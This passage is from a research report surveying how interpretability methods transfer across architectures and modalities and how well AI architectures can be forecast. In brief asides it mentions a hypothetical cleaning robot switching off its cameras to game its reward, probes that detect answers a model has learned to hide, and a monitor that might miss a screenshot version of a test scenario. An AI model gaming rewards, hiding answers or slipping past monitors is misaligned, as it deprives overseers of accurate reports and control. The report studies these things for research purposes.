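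This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn general lessons from small networks. The researchers suggest that real tasks might have something like a periodic table of features. With such a table, understanding a new network would mostly involve checking which of the listed features it uses. Compiling the table, however, would require studying more than one network.

### Whether larger models converge

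These differences may shrink as models improve. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. If different networks all learn to model the same reality, they might come to represent it similarly, even when one learns from text and another from images.

If the hypothesis is true, studying one capable model would teach researchers more about the next one than comparisons of small models suggest. The experiments on Mamba can't settle this because Wang and colleagues compared models of roughly the same size. They found a high degree of similarity but couldn't see whether it increases with scale.

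Convergence would also be of limited use to interpretability. Two models can both represent "lawyer" as closer to "judge" than to "bicycle" and still compute this differently. *A Toy Model of Universality* makes a similar objection to standard measures of similarity between networks, because networks may learn similar features in different ways. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, for example, Based and Mamba learned the same associations between keys and values but kept them in different places. If convergence is real, researchers could rely on it to learn what a model represents, but to remove a harmful mechanism they would still have to find it in each model.

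### Where the tools break

The methods that carried over most easily work on the residual stream, which transformers, Mamba and RWKV all have. Methods run into problems when they rely on a part that the new architecture lacks, or when they don't account for something it adds.

**Recurrent models** have no attention pattern to read. In a transformer, the output of an attention head at one word is a weighted sum of contributions from that word and earlier ones:

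output at word *t* = Σ *aₜₖ vₖ*, summed over words *k* up to *t*.

The weight *aₜₖ* shows how much word *t* draws on word *k*. A researcher can test whether that connection matters by setting this one weight to zero, a method called attention knock-out.

Mamba's state also contains contributions from all earlier words, but each update rescales the existing state. If every update kept 90% of the old state, a word's contribution would shrink to about 35% of its original size after ten more words. In Mamba, the proportion kept depends on the words themselves, so a later word can preserve an earlier word's contribution or erase it almost completely. Multiplying the updates together gives something like an attention weight, and researchers have extracted hidden attention matrices from Mamba in this way.

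But the convolution prevents using them for a knock-out. It blends each word with its neighbours and passes the result through a nonlinear function before anything enters the state, so no separate term belongs to "Jordan" alone and can be set to zero. Sharma and colleagues could only block a word's influence on all later words at once. This test still suggested that factual information moves through Mamba much as it does through GPT models, but it couldn't isolate the role of the last word in the prompt because it also disturbed all the words in between.

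Barez and colleagues list further questions about recurrent states that work on transformers hasn't addressed. These include whether states store features in superposition and how to follow a cause through a long series of updates.

**Mixture-of-experts models** do have attention patterns, but activation patching becomes harder to interpret. In such a layer, the output is

*y* = Σ *gᵢ*(*x*) *Eᵢ*(*x*), summed over the experts that the router selects,

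where *Eᵢ* is an expert and *gᵢ* is the weight that the router gives it. Suppose a researcher patches an activation in layer 10 to see whether it carries the information that the answer is "Paris". The effects unfold like this:

1. The patch changes the residual stream that reaches layer 11.
2. The router in layer 11 scores the experts on this new input. If expert 5 had narrowly beaten expert 2, the order may now reverse.
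3. Expert 2 processes the token with its own weights, and its output affects the routers in later layers.
4. The final answer changes.

The answer may have changed because the patched activation contained "Paris", or because the token went through a different part of the network. Barez and colleagues point out that these two effects are difficult to separate. A patch in an ordinary transformer also changes later computations, but those computations still use the same weights.

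One possible remedy is to run the patch twice, once normally and once with every router's original expert selections held fixed. The difference between the results would show how much of the effect came from rerouting. Sharma and colleagues did something similar in Mamba when they restored one activation while blocking particular paths out of it. But with routing fixed, some experts would receive inputs that the router would never have sent them, and their outputs might mean very little.

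Mixtures of experts may also have an advantage. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that individual experts might become interpretable if there are enough of them and few enough are active at a time. They add that many attempts to build this kind of sparsity into networks have hurt performance, and superposition has still returned.

**Hybrid models** have the problems of the designs they mix, because a fact can travel through either attention or the recurrent state. Cutting the attention link between "Jordan" and the end of the prompt might have no effect because the fact arrived through the state instead. A researcher who examined only the attention layers would wrongly conclude that the link didn't matter. Methods that work on the residual stream should work better, since both kinds of layer write to it.

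The experiments on Mamba and RWKV don't test that guess, though it is reasonable given how the separate parts behave. Paulo and colleagues left out StripedHyena, a 7-billion-parameter model, because it contains attention blocks. Arora and colleagues found that removing one component from Mamba changed where the model performed induction, so adding attention layers might change this too. A hybrid might perform retrieval in its attention layers and use its recurrent layers for something else, in which case circuits from pure Mamba models would be a poor guide.

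**Diffusion language models** can have the same layers as an ordinary transformer, but they are difficult because they generate text in a different order. Such a model might start with a reply of all blanks, propose words for many positions at once, keep some, and repeat until the text is complete.

The experiments on Mamba all needed a single number to show whether an intervention had worked, usually the probability of the next token, such as "basketball" or "Lucas". With a diffusion model, a researcher also has to decide which position to measure and at which step. The model might produce "Lucas" early and fill in the words before it later, or it might first form a sentence structure that puts the name somewhere else. An intervention at step 3 may leave every word unchanged at that step and still alter the reply at step 20.

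The logit lens also produces much more to read when applied to a diffusion model. For a transformer with 32 layers that writes 100 tokens one at a time, it gives 3,200 lists of words, one for each layer and token. For a diffusion model with as many layers that takes 50 steps to write 100 tokens, it gives 160,000, one for each layer, token and step.

Findings about left-to-right models may not hold for diffusion models. Sharma and colleagues explained the location of factual recall by the order in which a model reads. A diffusion model can use words on both sides of a name, so its recall should depend less on reaching the end of the name. If researchers patched a diffusion model and found recall at the same place, the explanation would be wrong. Recall spread over the whole sentence would support the explanation and show that one of the best examples of a finding that carries over between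 architectures depends on the order of generation.

### Results so far

| Method or finding | Source architecture | Target architecture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with activation differences | Transformer | Mamba, RWKV | Works, often with a somewhat smaller effect, according to Paulo and colleagues |
| Tuned lens | Transformer | Mamba, RWKV | Works, though Mamba's early layers return the input word |
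| Probes for answers that the model has learned to hide | Transformer | Mamba | Works about as well on average, with large differences between kinds of question |
| Activation patching and fact editing | Transformer | Mamba | Both work, but Sharma and colleagues had to find new places to edit |
| Attention knock-out | Transformer | Mamba | Carries over only in part, because researchers can't cut a single link |
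| Automated circuit discovery | Transformer | Mamba | Works after changes, though Ensign and Garriga-Alonso explain only part of the circuit |
| Where factual recall happens | Transformer | Mamba | Same positions in the text, different division of labour within layers |
| Features found by sparse autoencoders | Transformer | Mamba | Most are similar; Wang and colleagues report an average match of 0.74, against 0.76 for a retrained transformer |
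| Induction | Transformer | Mamba | Same general algorithm, but Arora and colleagues found it in different components and positions |
| Algorithm for group operations | MLP | Transformer | Same algorithm; the choice of features varies even between runs of one architecture |
| Activation patching | Ordinary transformer | Mixture of experts | Harder to interpret, because a patch can change which experts later layers use |
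| Next-token measures | Left-to-right language model | Diffusion language model | Need a new definition, because there may be no single next token |

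## Whether vision, multimodal and robot models need different methods

The comparisons between transformers and Mamba changed the layers and kept the data the same. Comparing language models with vision transformers does the reverse, since vision transformers have nearly the same layers but take images as input. If tools developed for language models also work on vision transformers, and on larger systems that combine images, text and actions, researchers lose little by starting with language models; otherwise, they will need to build new tools.

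### What changes when the input is an image

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The word "bank" enters the network as the same vector every time, so a researcher can collect a thousand sentences that contain it and compare them. A vision transformer has no fixed vocabulary and gets each input vector by multiplying the pixel values of a square patch by a matrix. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 colour values, and two photographs almost never contain exactly the same patch.

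The output differs too. In a GPT-type model, every position predicts the next token. A typical vision transformer classifier makes its prediction only from an extra position, the CLS token, which gathers information from all the patches.

Activation patching is also harder to set up for images. In text, a researcher can change "Eiffel Tower" to "Colosseum" without changing the rest of the sentence, but swapping the buildings in a photograph usually changes the sky and the people in front too. An image patch that showed a girder may now show a tree. If restoring an activation brings back the answer "Paris", the researcher can't tell which of these differences mattered.

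A crude solution is to add random noise to the picture until the model fails, then restore activations from the clean run. But a noisy picture may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model could fail for reasons that have little to do with the building. In a talk, *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, William Rudman of Brown University attributed the small amount of work on multimodal models to a lack of effective ways to corrupt images, and presented NOTICE, a method that avoids this kind of noise.

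Researchers can also draw the images themselves. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, used pictures of a few coloured shapes aligned with the model's patches, so they knew which patches held a given shape, such as a red heart. They then changed the question instead of corrupting the picture. If a model is given the same image after "How many shapes are red?" and after "How many shapes are blue?", any difference in its activations at the red heart must come from the wording of the question.

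Naming features is the remaining difficulty. When a language feature is active on twenty passages about loans, "finance" is a reasonable first guess. Twenty photographs that activate an image feature may share a colour, a texture, a camera angle and a type of object, and the researcher has to guess which of these activates the feature.

CLIP can help here, because it places images and captions in one space, where a picture of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog". To label a direction *v* in that space, a researcher can embed a long list of phrases and choose the closest:

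label = the phrase *t* that maximises cos(*v*, text(*t*)).

According to Joseph, Yossi Gandelsman and colleagues broke CLIP's image representations into parts and found attention heads that specialise in colours, locations or shapes. They could also remove heads that respond to misleading cues. However, the quality of the labels depends on the list of candidate phrases, and the formula always returns a phrase, even for a direction that tracks something nobody has named. The formula also works only for directions that lie in CLIP's shared space or that a researcher can map into it.

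### Vision transformers

Joseph applied the logit lens to a vision transformer by passing the vector at each patch to the final classifier, which had only ever received the CLS token. For a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the classifier labelled the cat's patches as a cat and the toilet's patches as a toilet. These labels formed a rough map of the objects in the picture, although nobody had trained the model to locate objects.

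The lens also showed the answer for the animal changing with depth, from dog at the input to layer 9 to cat one layer later. It worked badly in early layers, as it does in language models. Joseph presented these as preliminary results on a handful of pictures, but she noted that Gandelsman and colleagues had obtained similar maps from CLIP, and that those maps outperformed earlier methods that also had no training on the task.

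Activation patching also worked, using the same procedure researchers use on language models. Joseph found a single attention head in layer 11 whose output at the CLS token could switch the model's answer from tabby cat to Border Collie. The head collected information from the patches that showed the cat's ears and face. This one switch between two animals doesn't explain how the network recognises cats.

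Sparse autoencoders needed more adjustment for vision models. When Joseph and colleagues trained them on vision transformers for Prisma, effective ones could have more than 500 active features per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token for autoencoders trained on GPT-2. At 500 per patch, a researcher would have 25,000 active features to read for a 50-patch image, versus 600 to 3,700 for a 50-token passage in GPT-2.

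A patch may contain more information than a token, since it has colour, texture, edges and a place in a larger object. These autoencoders may also divide the information badly, and a better design might need fewer features. In some cases, replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction lowered the model's loss, whereas the same substitution made GPT-4 considerably worse at predicting text. A classifier can ignore most of the detail in a photograph, so an autoencoder that discards some of it might do no harm.

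Patching works unchanged on vision transformers, given a suitable pair of images. The logit lens also works unchanged, but its vocabulary is the classifier's categories. Sparse autoencoders work only after researchers give up much of the sparsity that was supposed to make their features readable.

### The same question about a text and a picture

Vision-language models allow a more direct comparison, because one network can answer the same question about text or an image. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters), Pixtral and Gemma 3 (12 billion each) on matching questions about texts and images. In the counting task, the model received either a list of objects or a picture of them, and had to say how many bananas there were. The other tasks covered arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks,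 and the mood of a scene. The models mostly did better on the text versions.

To find a circuit for each task and modality, the researchers:

1. paired each prompt with another that had a different answer;
2. estimated how much each attention head and MLP neuron contributed to the model's preference for the right answer, using a gradient-based shortcut because patching them one by one would take too long;
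3. kept the highest-scoring components and gave all the others their activations from the paired prompt;
4. enlarged the circuit until it preserved more than 80% of the preference.

They measured the preference as LD, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the paired prompt's answer. The share that a circuit preserves, its faithfulness, is

*F* = (LD_circuit − LD_none) / (LD_full − LD_none),

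where LD_none is the value when every component has the other prompt's activations. If LD is 5 in the full model, −5 with nothing preserved and 3.5 with only the circuit intact, *F* is 0.85. Text circuits needed 7% of the model's components on average and image circuits 15%, partly because an image occupies more positions.

Next they measured how many components the two circuits shared. Large circuits overlap somewhat by chance, so they corrected for the overlap of random circuits of the same size:

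corrected overlap = (overlap − random overlap) / (1 − random overlap).

The average was only 18%. The figure was close to zero at the positions that held the list or picture, 12% at the words of the question, and 38% at the last token, where the model produces its answer. The 12% is surprising because the question was worded almost identically in both versions.

Different components can still do the same job, so Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts of the text and image circuits. Swapping the components that process the question, or those that produce the answer, made little difference. Swapping the components that process the list or picture worked no better than using random ones. This last comparison is rougher than the others because no image patch corresponds to the word "banana", so the researchers had to ignore where in the data each component acted.

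The researchers also found a possible reason why models do worse on images than on text. As image tokens pass through the language model, their vectors gradually become more like those of the matching text, but much of this happens after later positions have already taken information from them. The researchers therefore tried back-patching, which records the image tokens' activations in a late layer and inserts them into an earlier layer on a second run. This raised accuracy on images by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the gap with text.

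The gains ranged from 0.3 points, for Qwen on factual recall, to 17.8 points, for Pixtral on the mood of a scene. The researchers searched over pairs of layers and kept the best, which may overstate the gains. Some of the gain could also come from processing the tokens twice. But when they did the same with text prompts, the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases, so extra processing probably doesn't explain all of it.

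The circuit-finding method therefore carried over from text to images with some adaptation, but the circuits only partly did. A researcher who knew exactly how Gemma 3 counts words in a list would know something about how it reads the question and states the answer when it counts objects in a picture, but almost nothing about how it processes the objects.

### Language tools on image tokens

Song and colleagues applied two of the simplest tools for interpreting language models directly to image tokens in Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL3. They put the question before the picture and trained a linear probe to tell, from an object's image tokens, whether the question was about that object. The probe was at chance in early layers and became accurate in the middle and late layers. When the prompt described the objects without asking about one, the probe stayed at chance in every layer.

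The researchers then computed a steering vector from the difference between an object's activations when the question was about it and when it wasn't. In a picture with one green shape, adding the vector to a blue cross's activations could make the model count two green shapes. Such interventions worked about 60% of the time for counting questions and nearly always for yes-or-no and spatial questions. Vectors computed from the drawings also worked on 100 real photographs, though the researchers had chosen uncluttered ones.

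These tools needed almost no adaptation. But the experiment shows that a model can represent the same image patch differently depending on what someone asks about it. Researchers who catalogued a model's image features without a prompt would miss this.

Tools built for text-only models might also be useful for multimodal ones. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) isolated the connection between a vision transformer and a language model by freezing both and training only a linear map between them. The language model's weights never changed, so it had to handle images with what it had learned from text.

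Developers normally change the language model when they add images. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) took sparse autoencoders trained on three text-only language models and continued training them on the multimodal models built from those language models. Training on image tokens changed the features a great deal in early layers, where the image encoder's vectors don't yet resemble text vectors. Training on text tokens alone gave better reconstructions, and these tokens still carry visual information because they can attend to the image.

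Batra and colleagues counted a feature as altered by multimodal training if it was active during questions about images and was among the quarter of features whose directions had changed most. About 5%, 20% and 13% of features qualified in the three models. This rule caps the figure at 25%, so the other 80% to 95% of features may also have changed. The results are more useful for finding interesting features than for estimating how much of the original language model survives.

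The altered features did turn out to be useful. To remove one, the researchers subtracted from each text token's vector *h* the part that points along the feature's direction *v*, which has length 1:

*h* ← *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*.

Removing the strongest spatial features one at a time lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 6% to 31%, but changed accuracy on general questions about images by at most 1.5%. The test used the kinds of images that most activated each feature, so it measured the effect where it should be largest. In a safety test, removing other features made multimodal attacks 24% less successful on average.

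### Tracing a circuit from picture to answer

In a more ambitious study, *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to trace the path from a picture to an answer through individual features in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, as researchers had already done for text.

They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what an MLP block does. A transcoder takes the MLP's input *x* and predicts its output from a few active features:

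MLP(*x*) ≈ *W*₂ TopK(ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)) + *b*₂,

where TopK keeps the largest activations, 48 in this case, and sets the rest to zero. Replacing all 34 MLP blocks with transcoders gives a model in which researchers can calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones. Transcoders trained on both images and text imitated the MLPs better on their own kind of data than transcoders trained only on text did on theirs, most clearly in the middle layers.

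Labelling the features required a new step. Gemma's image encoder divides a picture into 4,096 patches and condenses them into 256 tokens. Its layers mix information from across the picture, so a feature active on one token may depend on something elsewhere in the picture. Yang and colleagues traced the encoder's attention backwards to see which regions each token drew on, and displayed those regions beside the feature. They acknowledge that these maps can be hard to read and sometimes miss the relevant region.

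In their best demonstration, they gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". They suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated the ones they had found for Earth. The later features changed to ones about Earth, and so did the answer. The picture of Mars also activated features for space shuttles, although it didn't show one.

Features that combined an object's appearance with its meaning emerged only around layer 20 of 34. This fits Nikankin and colleagues' finding, reached by a different method, that image tokens come to resemble text late. The researchers also traced why the model miscounts a hand with six fingers. Features for hands in general activated the features for "five" and outweighed the weaker signal for six.

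This is the clearest case in which a method for language models worked only after it had been heavily adapted. It also took a lot of compute. Training took about 60 hours on eight high-end GPUs, and collecting examples to label about 1,000 features in one circuit took another 20 GPU-hours. People then had to group the features by hand. The tests were mostly individual examples in one model, so they show that the method can find real mechanisms, but not how often it does.

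### Robot models

Many vision-language-action models, which control robots, combine a vision-language model with an action expert, a network that turns the vision-language model's representations into a short series of movements. Researchers who study language models have never had to explain a component like the action expert.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied five such models and one robot model that takes no instructions. The experiments covered more than 420,000 task attempts, nearly all in simulation. One experiment tested the common practice of averaging activations over positions before analysing them.

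The robot model π0.5 plans 50 positions of movement at once. Researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on each position separately and another on the average of all 50, then ran the robot on the reconstructed activations. The autoencoder trained on averages explained more than 95% of the variation in its data, which is normally an excellent result. But π0.5 almost always failed when it ran on its reconstructions, compared with its usual success rate of about 90%. The average no longer distinguished reaching for an object from gripping it or finishing the task.

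The other models did not all behave this way. The table gives the rate at which each model completed its task.

| Model | Reconstructed position by position | Reconstructed from the average |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |

Averaging destroyed the information robots need to act in two of the five models, so other researchers overstate the result when they cite the work as showing that averaging does this in general. Even in OpenVLA-OFT, the damage disappeared when the researchers wrote the reconstruction back as a residual instead of replacing the activation. Nobody could have predicted from the autoencoder's score which models would fail, so a researcher has to check by running the robot.

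The clearest failure occurred in the original OpenVLA, which is the most like a language model in that it outputs movements as tokens. Inserting a sparse autoencoder reduced its success rate to 0% at every layer except the last. A small reconstruction error can make the model choose a different movement token, and even a slightly different movement can make a robot arm miss a cup. Chatbots tolerate such errors better because a reply with a slightly different word usually still makes sense.

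Activation patching needed little change to work on robot models. Grant and colleagues recorded a model's activations while the robot did one task, then inserted them when it had a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of the steps that they could classify, π0.5's movements were closer to those of the first task. The figures were 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T. A real robot arm running π0.5 switched to the task the activations came from in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, and it never switched without the insertion.

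The researchers conclude that π0.5 stores movements tied to fixed places in the workspace, which could explain why such robots fail when someone moves an object a few centimetres. When they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres on a real robot arm's table and inserted the activations from before the move, the arm went to the old place every time.

This experiment shows that the last two of the action expert's 18 layers contain the movement, but not that the model is unable to adjust it. The researchers overwrote all 50 positions in those two layers throughout the task. Little computation happens after that, so the arm would probably replay the old movement regardless of what the earlier layers represented about the scene. When the researchers left the activations alone, the arm went to the object's new position.

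Linear probes also worked unchanged. Probes on the late layers of every model that takes instructions classified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy. The robots often did not act on that information. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 attempts.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked at how instructions influence the action experts of π0.5 and a newer GR00T model. They changed the wording of instructions, for example from "left" to "right", and patched activations from the original wording back in. Because patching every layer and position separately is slow, researchers often estimate the effects with attribution patching:

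estimated effect ≈ (*a*_original − *a*_changed) · ∇*M*.

Here *a* is an activation and ∇*M* describes how a tiny change to it would alter *M*, the measure of the model's performance. The estimate is good if the effect grows in proportion to the size of the change, but it can be badly wrong if a small change has no effect and a larger one makes the model produce a different movement.

In GR00T, the estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the effects of real patching. In π0.5, the correlation was only 0.089. The estimates were worst for direction words, where the estimated effect was slightly positive in several layers but the effect of real patching was strongly negative. Leaving those words out barely improved the correlation.

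Language researchers also use this shortcut. Nikankin and colleagues used a more careful version of it to find their circuits, then tested the circuits by intervening. The results for π0.5 are a good reason to require that test for robot models.

### Image generators

The evidence is thinnest for diffusion models. According to Joseph, they require a conceptual leap largely because of their denoising steps. The same weights run at every step, but on very different inputs. For example, the part of an image that contains an eye at step 40 of 50 is mostly noise at step 2. A researcher who finds a feature for eyes at step 40 has to check whether it is active at step 2, and whether it means the same thing there. A patch at step 10 also changes the input to the 40 steps that follow, as it would in a diffusion language model.

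The action experts provide some indirect evidence, because those in π0.5 and GR00T are denoising networks as well. They start from random movements and refine them. During training, the network sees a mixture of noise and the correct movement,

*xₜ* = (1 − *t*) × noise + *t* × movement,

and learns to predict the movement minus the noise, which is the direction to go. If the noise is 0.2 and the correct value is 1.0, it should predict 0.8.

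Activation patching gave usable results in both of these networks, and sparse autoencoders worked in both if researchers chose the right positions, so nothing about denoising rules out either tool. But Wulff and Cangelosi measured how a patch changed the predicted direction, not how its effects accumulated over a full series of steps, and a plan of 50 movements is much simpler than a picture.

The survey by Lin and colleagues covers existing work on image generators. For now, it seems that interpretability tools built for language models can be adapted to image generators, but that a complete account will also need methods for following a feature from one step to the next. Researchers who study ordinary language models have had no reason to develop such methods.

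### What this does to the language-first view

Nanda argued for studying language models on the assumption that only some of what researchers learn from one kind of model carries over to another. The fraction depends heavily on the second model, and is high for one that converts pictures into tokens and answers in text, but lower for an action expert.

Many frontier language models now accept images, which mostly supports the language-first view. A researcher studying one of these models can examine how it handles pictures without joining a separate field, and simple tools such as probes and steering vectors seem to work with little change. The fusion critic's guess that other modalities would not be a fundamental obstacle looks about right for these models.

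But the same evidence is also a reason not to study them only through text. If Claude resembles the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, it would at first process a screenshot of one of Anthropic's invented scenarios with different components from those it uses for the written version, and the processing would become similar later. A monitor applied near the answer might then work for both versions, while one applied to the scenario itself might fail on the screenshot.

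Some failures also begin in the image encoder, before the language model receives anything. Rudman reports that image encoders in multimodal models place geometrically different shapes in the same region of representation space, and that the models score close to zero when asked to count the sides of abstract shapes. If the encoder has lost the difference between two shapes, no tool applied to the language model can recover it, so researchers have to study the encoder.

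Tools built for language models may be able to show which task a robot has chosen, but they reveal much less about how it will carry the task out, including where its arm will go. Grant and colleagues removed the instruction and edited the vision-language part of the model at the positions where the instruction would have been. This made the robot choose the right task again in four of the five models. Movement also matters for safety, because a robot that has understood its instructions perfectly can still hurt someone by reaching for the wrong place.

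## How well the architecture of transformative AI can be predicted

Interpretability tools and findings carry over only partly to new kinds of model, so it would help researchers to know in advance which modalities and architecture transformative AI will use. Nanda's case for studying language models depends on a forecast about modality, while Sharkey and colleagues' warning about transformers is a forecast about architecture. Forecasts about modality are much more likely to be right than forecasts about architecture.

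### What people expected before the transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, begins by saying that recurrent and convolutional networks dominated work on turning one sequence into another. The paper focused on translation. From English to German, the transformer beat the best earlier results by over 2 points on BLEU, a score that compares a machine's translation with human ones, and it took much less time to train. Chicago Booth's *Can AI Map Wall Street's Genome?* notes that this looked like a technical advance on an engineering problem.

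Even some people who adopted the transformer immediately didn't predict how important it would become. Sasha Rush was developing translation software when the transformer paper came out, and he wrote a well-known guide that explains the paper alongside working code. In an interview with Chris Potts of Stanford, *Podcast episode* (2022), he said the design was obviously useful for translation, but he doubted he could have foreseen its importance for the rest of machine learning.

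Many safety researchers had in mind reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Chris Olah co-wrote, used an imaginary cleaning robot as its example. The robot might knock over a vase to finish sooner, or switch off its cameras because its reward depended on seeing no mess. Reinforcement learning was a reasonable guess, since DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used it, had beaten one of the world's best Go players a few months before the paper appeared.

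Then in 2020 GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, turned out to do many tasks that nobody had trained it for. Developers later returned to reinforcement learning to train language models to reason and use tools. The safety researchers were partly right about how developers would train advanced systems, but they didn't foresee that text prediction would come first. Developers can use reinforcement learning with any architecture, so expecting it gave the researchers little guidance about which layers to study.

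By 2016, the best recurrent translation models already used an attention mechanism to connect their encoder and decoder. The transformer, introduced in 2017, kept attention and dropped the recurrence. A forecaster in 2016 could therefore have found the main component of the next architecture in existing models, but would have had trouble knowing which component to pick.

### The wager between Frankle and Rush

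By October 2022 Rush, then at Cornell Tech and Hugging Face, had made a public bet with Jonathan Frankle of Harvard about how long the transformer would last. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like" model would still have the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027, and Rush bet that it wouldn't.

One of Rush's reasons was his interest in S4, an early state space model that was doing well on various tasks. The other was that he had prepared a talk on what had changed about transformers in five years and concluded, rather pessimistically, that nothing important had. Datasets and training had improved, but code from 2017 would still have looked familiar. He wanted to believe that someone like Albert Gu, who worked on S4 in a lab with a fairly small budget, could come up with something radically new.

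He told Potts that he expected to lose. To train a very large model, developers have to plan years ahead, collect the computing power and build the systems, so he thought they would avoid major changes even if a better architecture existed. He said the wager was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

Gu then helped develop Mamba from S4, and Nvidia now uses a later version of Mamba's layers in its Nemotron 3 models. But Nemotron 3 also has attention layers, and the proposition doesn't cover models with both.

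The bet has not been settled, and forecasters disagree about it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters answering *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* put the chance that transformers would still lead at 72% in October 2024 (13 forecasters), 90% in February 2025 (16) and 98% by late 2025 (20). Traders on Manifold, who bet play money, were much less sure, with prices implying a 56% chance in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

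Both groups were forecasting roughly the same event. Looking at what developers have been building helps explain why their forecasts differed so much.

### What open-weight models use in late 2026

Attention layers compare every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model must also store values for all the earlier tokens. Dubach estimates in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that these values take up roughly 320 gigabytes when a 70-billion-parameter model reads a million tokens. Developers who want models to read whole libraries of code therefore have a strong reason to look for layers with fixed-size memory.

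The most popular substitute in recent open-weight models is a group of layers related to DeltaNet, one of the recurrent designs that Arora and colleagues compared with attention. Each layer carries a table *W*, which maps keys to values. Every new token brings a key *κ* and a value *v*, and the layer then does the following:

1. It fades the old contents of the table, which become *WD*.
2. It looks up the new key in the faded table and gets *WDκ*.
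3. It computes the error, *r* = *v* − *WDκ*.
4. It corrects the table by a fraction *β* of that error: *W*_new = *WD* + *β r κ*ᵀ.

Suppose the key has length 1, nothing fades, the table returns 4 for this key, and the new value is 10. With *β* = 0.5, the table will return 7 next time. With *β* = 1, it will return 10, so the new value has replaced the old one.

According to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), the two main versions differ in how they fade the table. Gated DeltaNet fades all of it at a single rate. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) uses a separate rate for each dimension of the key, so it can keep some information while quickly forgetting the rest.

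A table of fixed size can't keep every detail of a long text, so developers usually retain some attention layers for exact lookups. Sebastian Raschka's *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures* lists the layers of many open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B has 48 layers, all of which use attention, and stores 96 kibibytes per token. Qwen3-Next also has 48 layers, but only 12 use attention, and it stores 24 kibibytes per token. Over 131,072 tokens, this adds up to 12 gibibytes for Qwen3-30B and 3 for Qwen3-Next.

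Other developers have made similar choices, though not all have. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes the company's largest model as having 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers, 69 of which use KDA. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes a model from Z.ai, another Chinese company, that mixes layer types in nearly the same proportions. Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* covers Laguna S 2.1, which instead uses attention in every layer but restricts most layers to nearby tokens.

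| Model | Released | Recurrent or linear-attention layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 12 |
| MiniMax M2 | October 2025 | none | 62 |
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 20 KDA | 7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | none | 78 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 69 KDA | 24 |
| Laguna S 2.1 | July 2026 | none | 48 |
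| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2026 | 34 KDA | 11 |

Alibaba kept the ratio of three Gated DeltaNet layers to one attention layer in Qwen3.5, its February 2026 flagship model. Several companies settled on about 3:1, which suggests that the ratio works, though they read each other's papers and may have copied it.

In early 2026, the Allen Institute for AI reported that a hybrid model it trained had several advantages over its own transformer. Its paper, *Olmo Hybrid*, also says there was no consensus on whether such gains justified the risk and effort of scaling hybrids up, though Moonshot AI went ahead and did so four months later.

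MiniMax, by contrast, had returned to full attention for M2. According to Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs*, it did so because it found that linear attention seemed fine on ordinary prompts but was inaccurate on reasoning and long conversations. These abilities matter most for AI agents. Moonshot AI nevertheless released Kimi Linear in the same month, and then used its design in a model almost 60 times as large.

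Hybrids remain a minority. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts the mechanisms in 138 entries of his gallery in late 2026. Thirty-one combine attention with recurrent or linear-attention layers, and one, xLSTM 7B, has no self-attention. Most of the other 106 use some form of attention throughout, though a few, such as Liquid AI's LFM2.5 models, use short convolutions in most of their layers. The gallery is one person's selection, and because it goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, it understates how common hybrids are among new models.

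The best open-weight models don't point to one architecture either. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open-weight models, ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash highest for intelligence in November 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a hybrid. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has no recurrent layers, and saves computing power by compressing what its attention layers store and having them read only part of it.

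### Whether a hybrid counts as a transformer

The wager's outcome could depend on how people classify a model like Kimi K3. Its chance of resolving yes is roughly

P(yes) = P(attention-only model leads) + P(hybrid leads) × P(hybrid counts as a transformer).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that both groups of forecasters give an attention-only model a 60% chance of leading and a hybrid a 38% chance. Forecasters who are sure that hybrids count should then answer 98%, while those who see only a 10% chance that hybrids count should answer 64%. A disagreement about the definition could therefore produce the entire gap between Metaculus and Manifold, even if both groups expected the same models.

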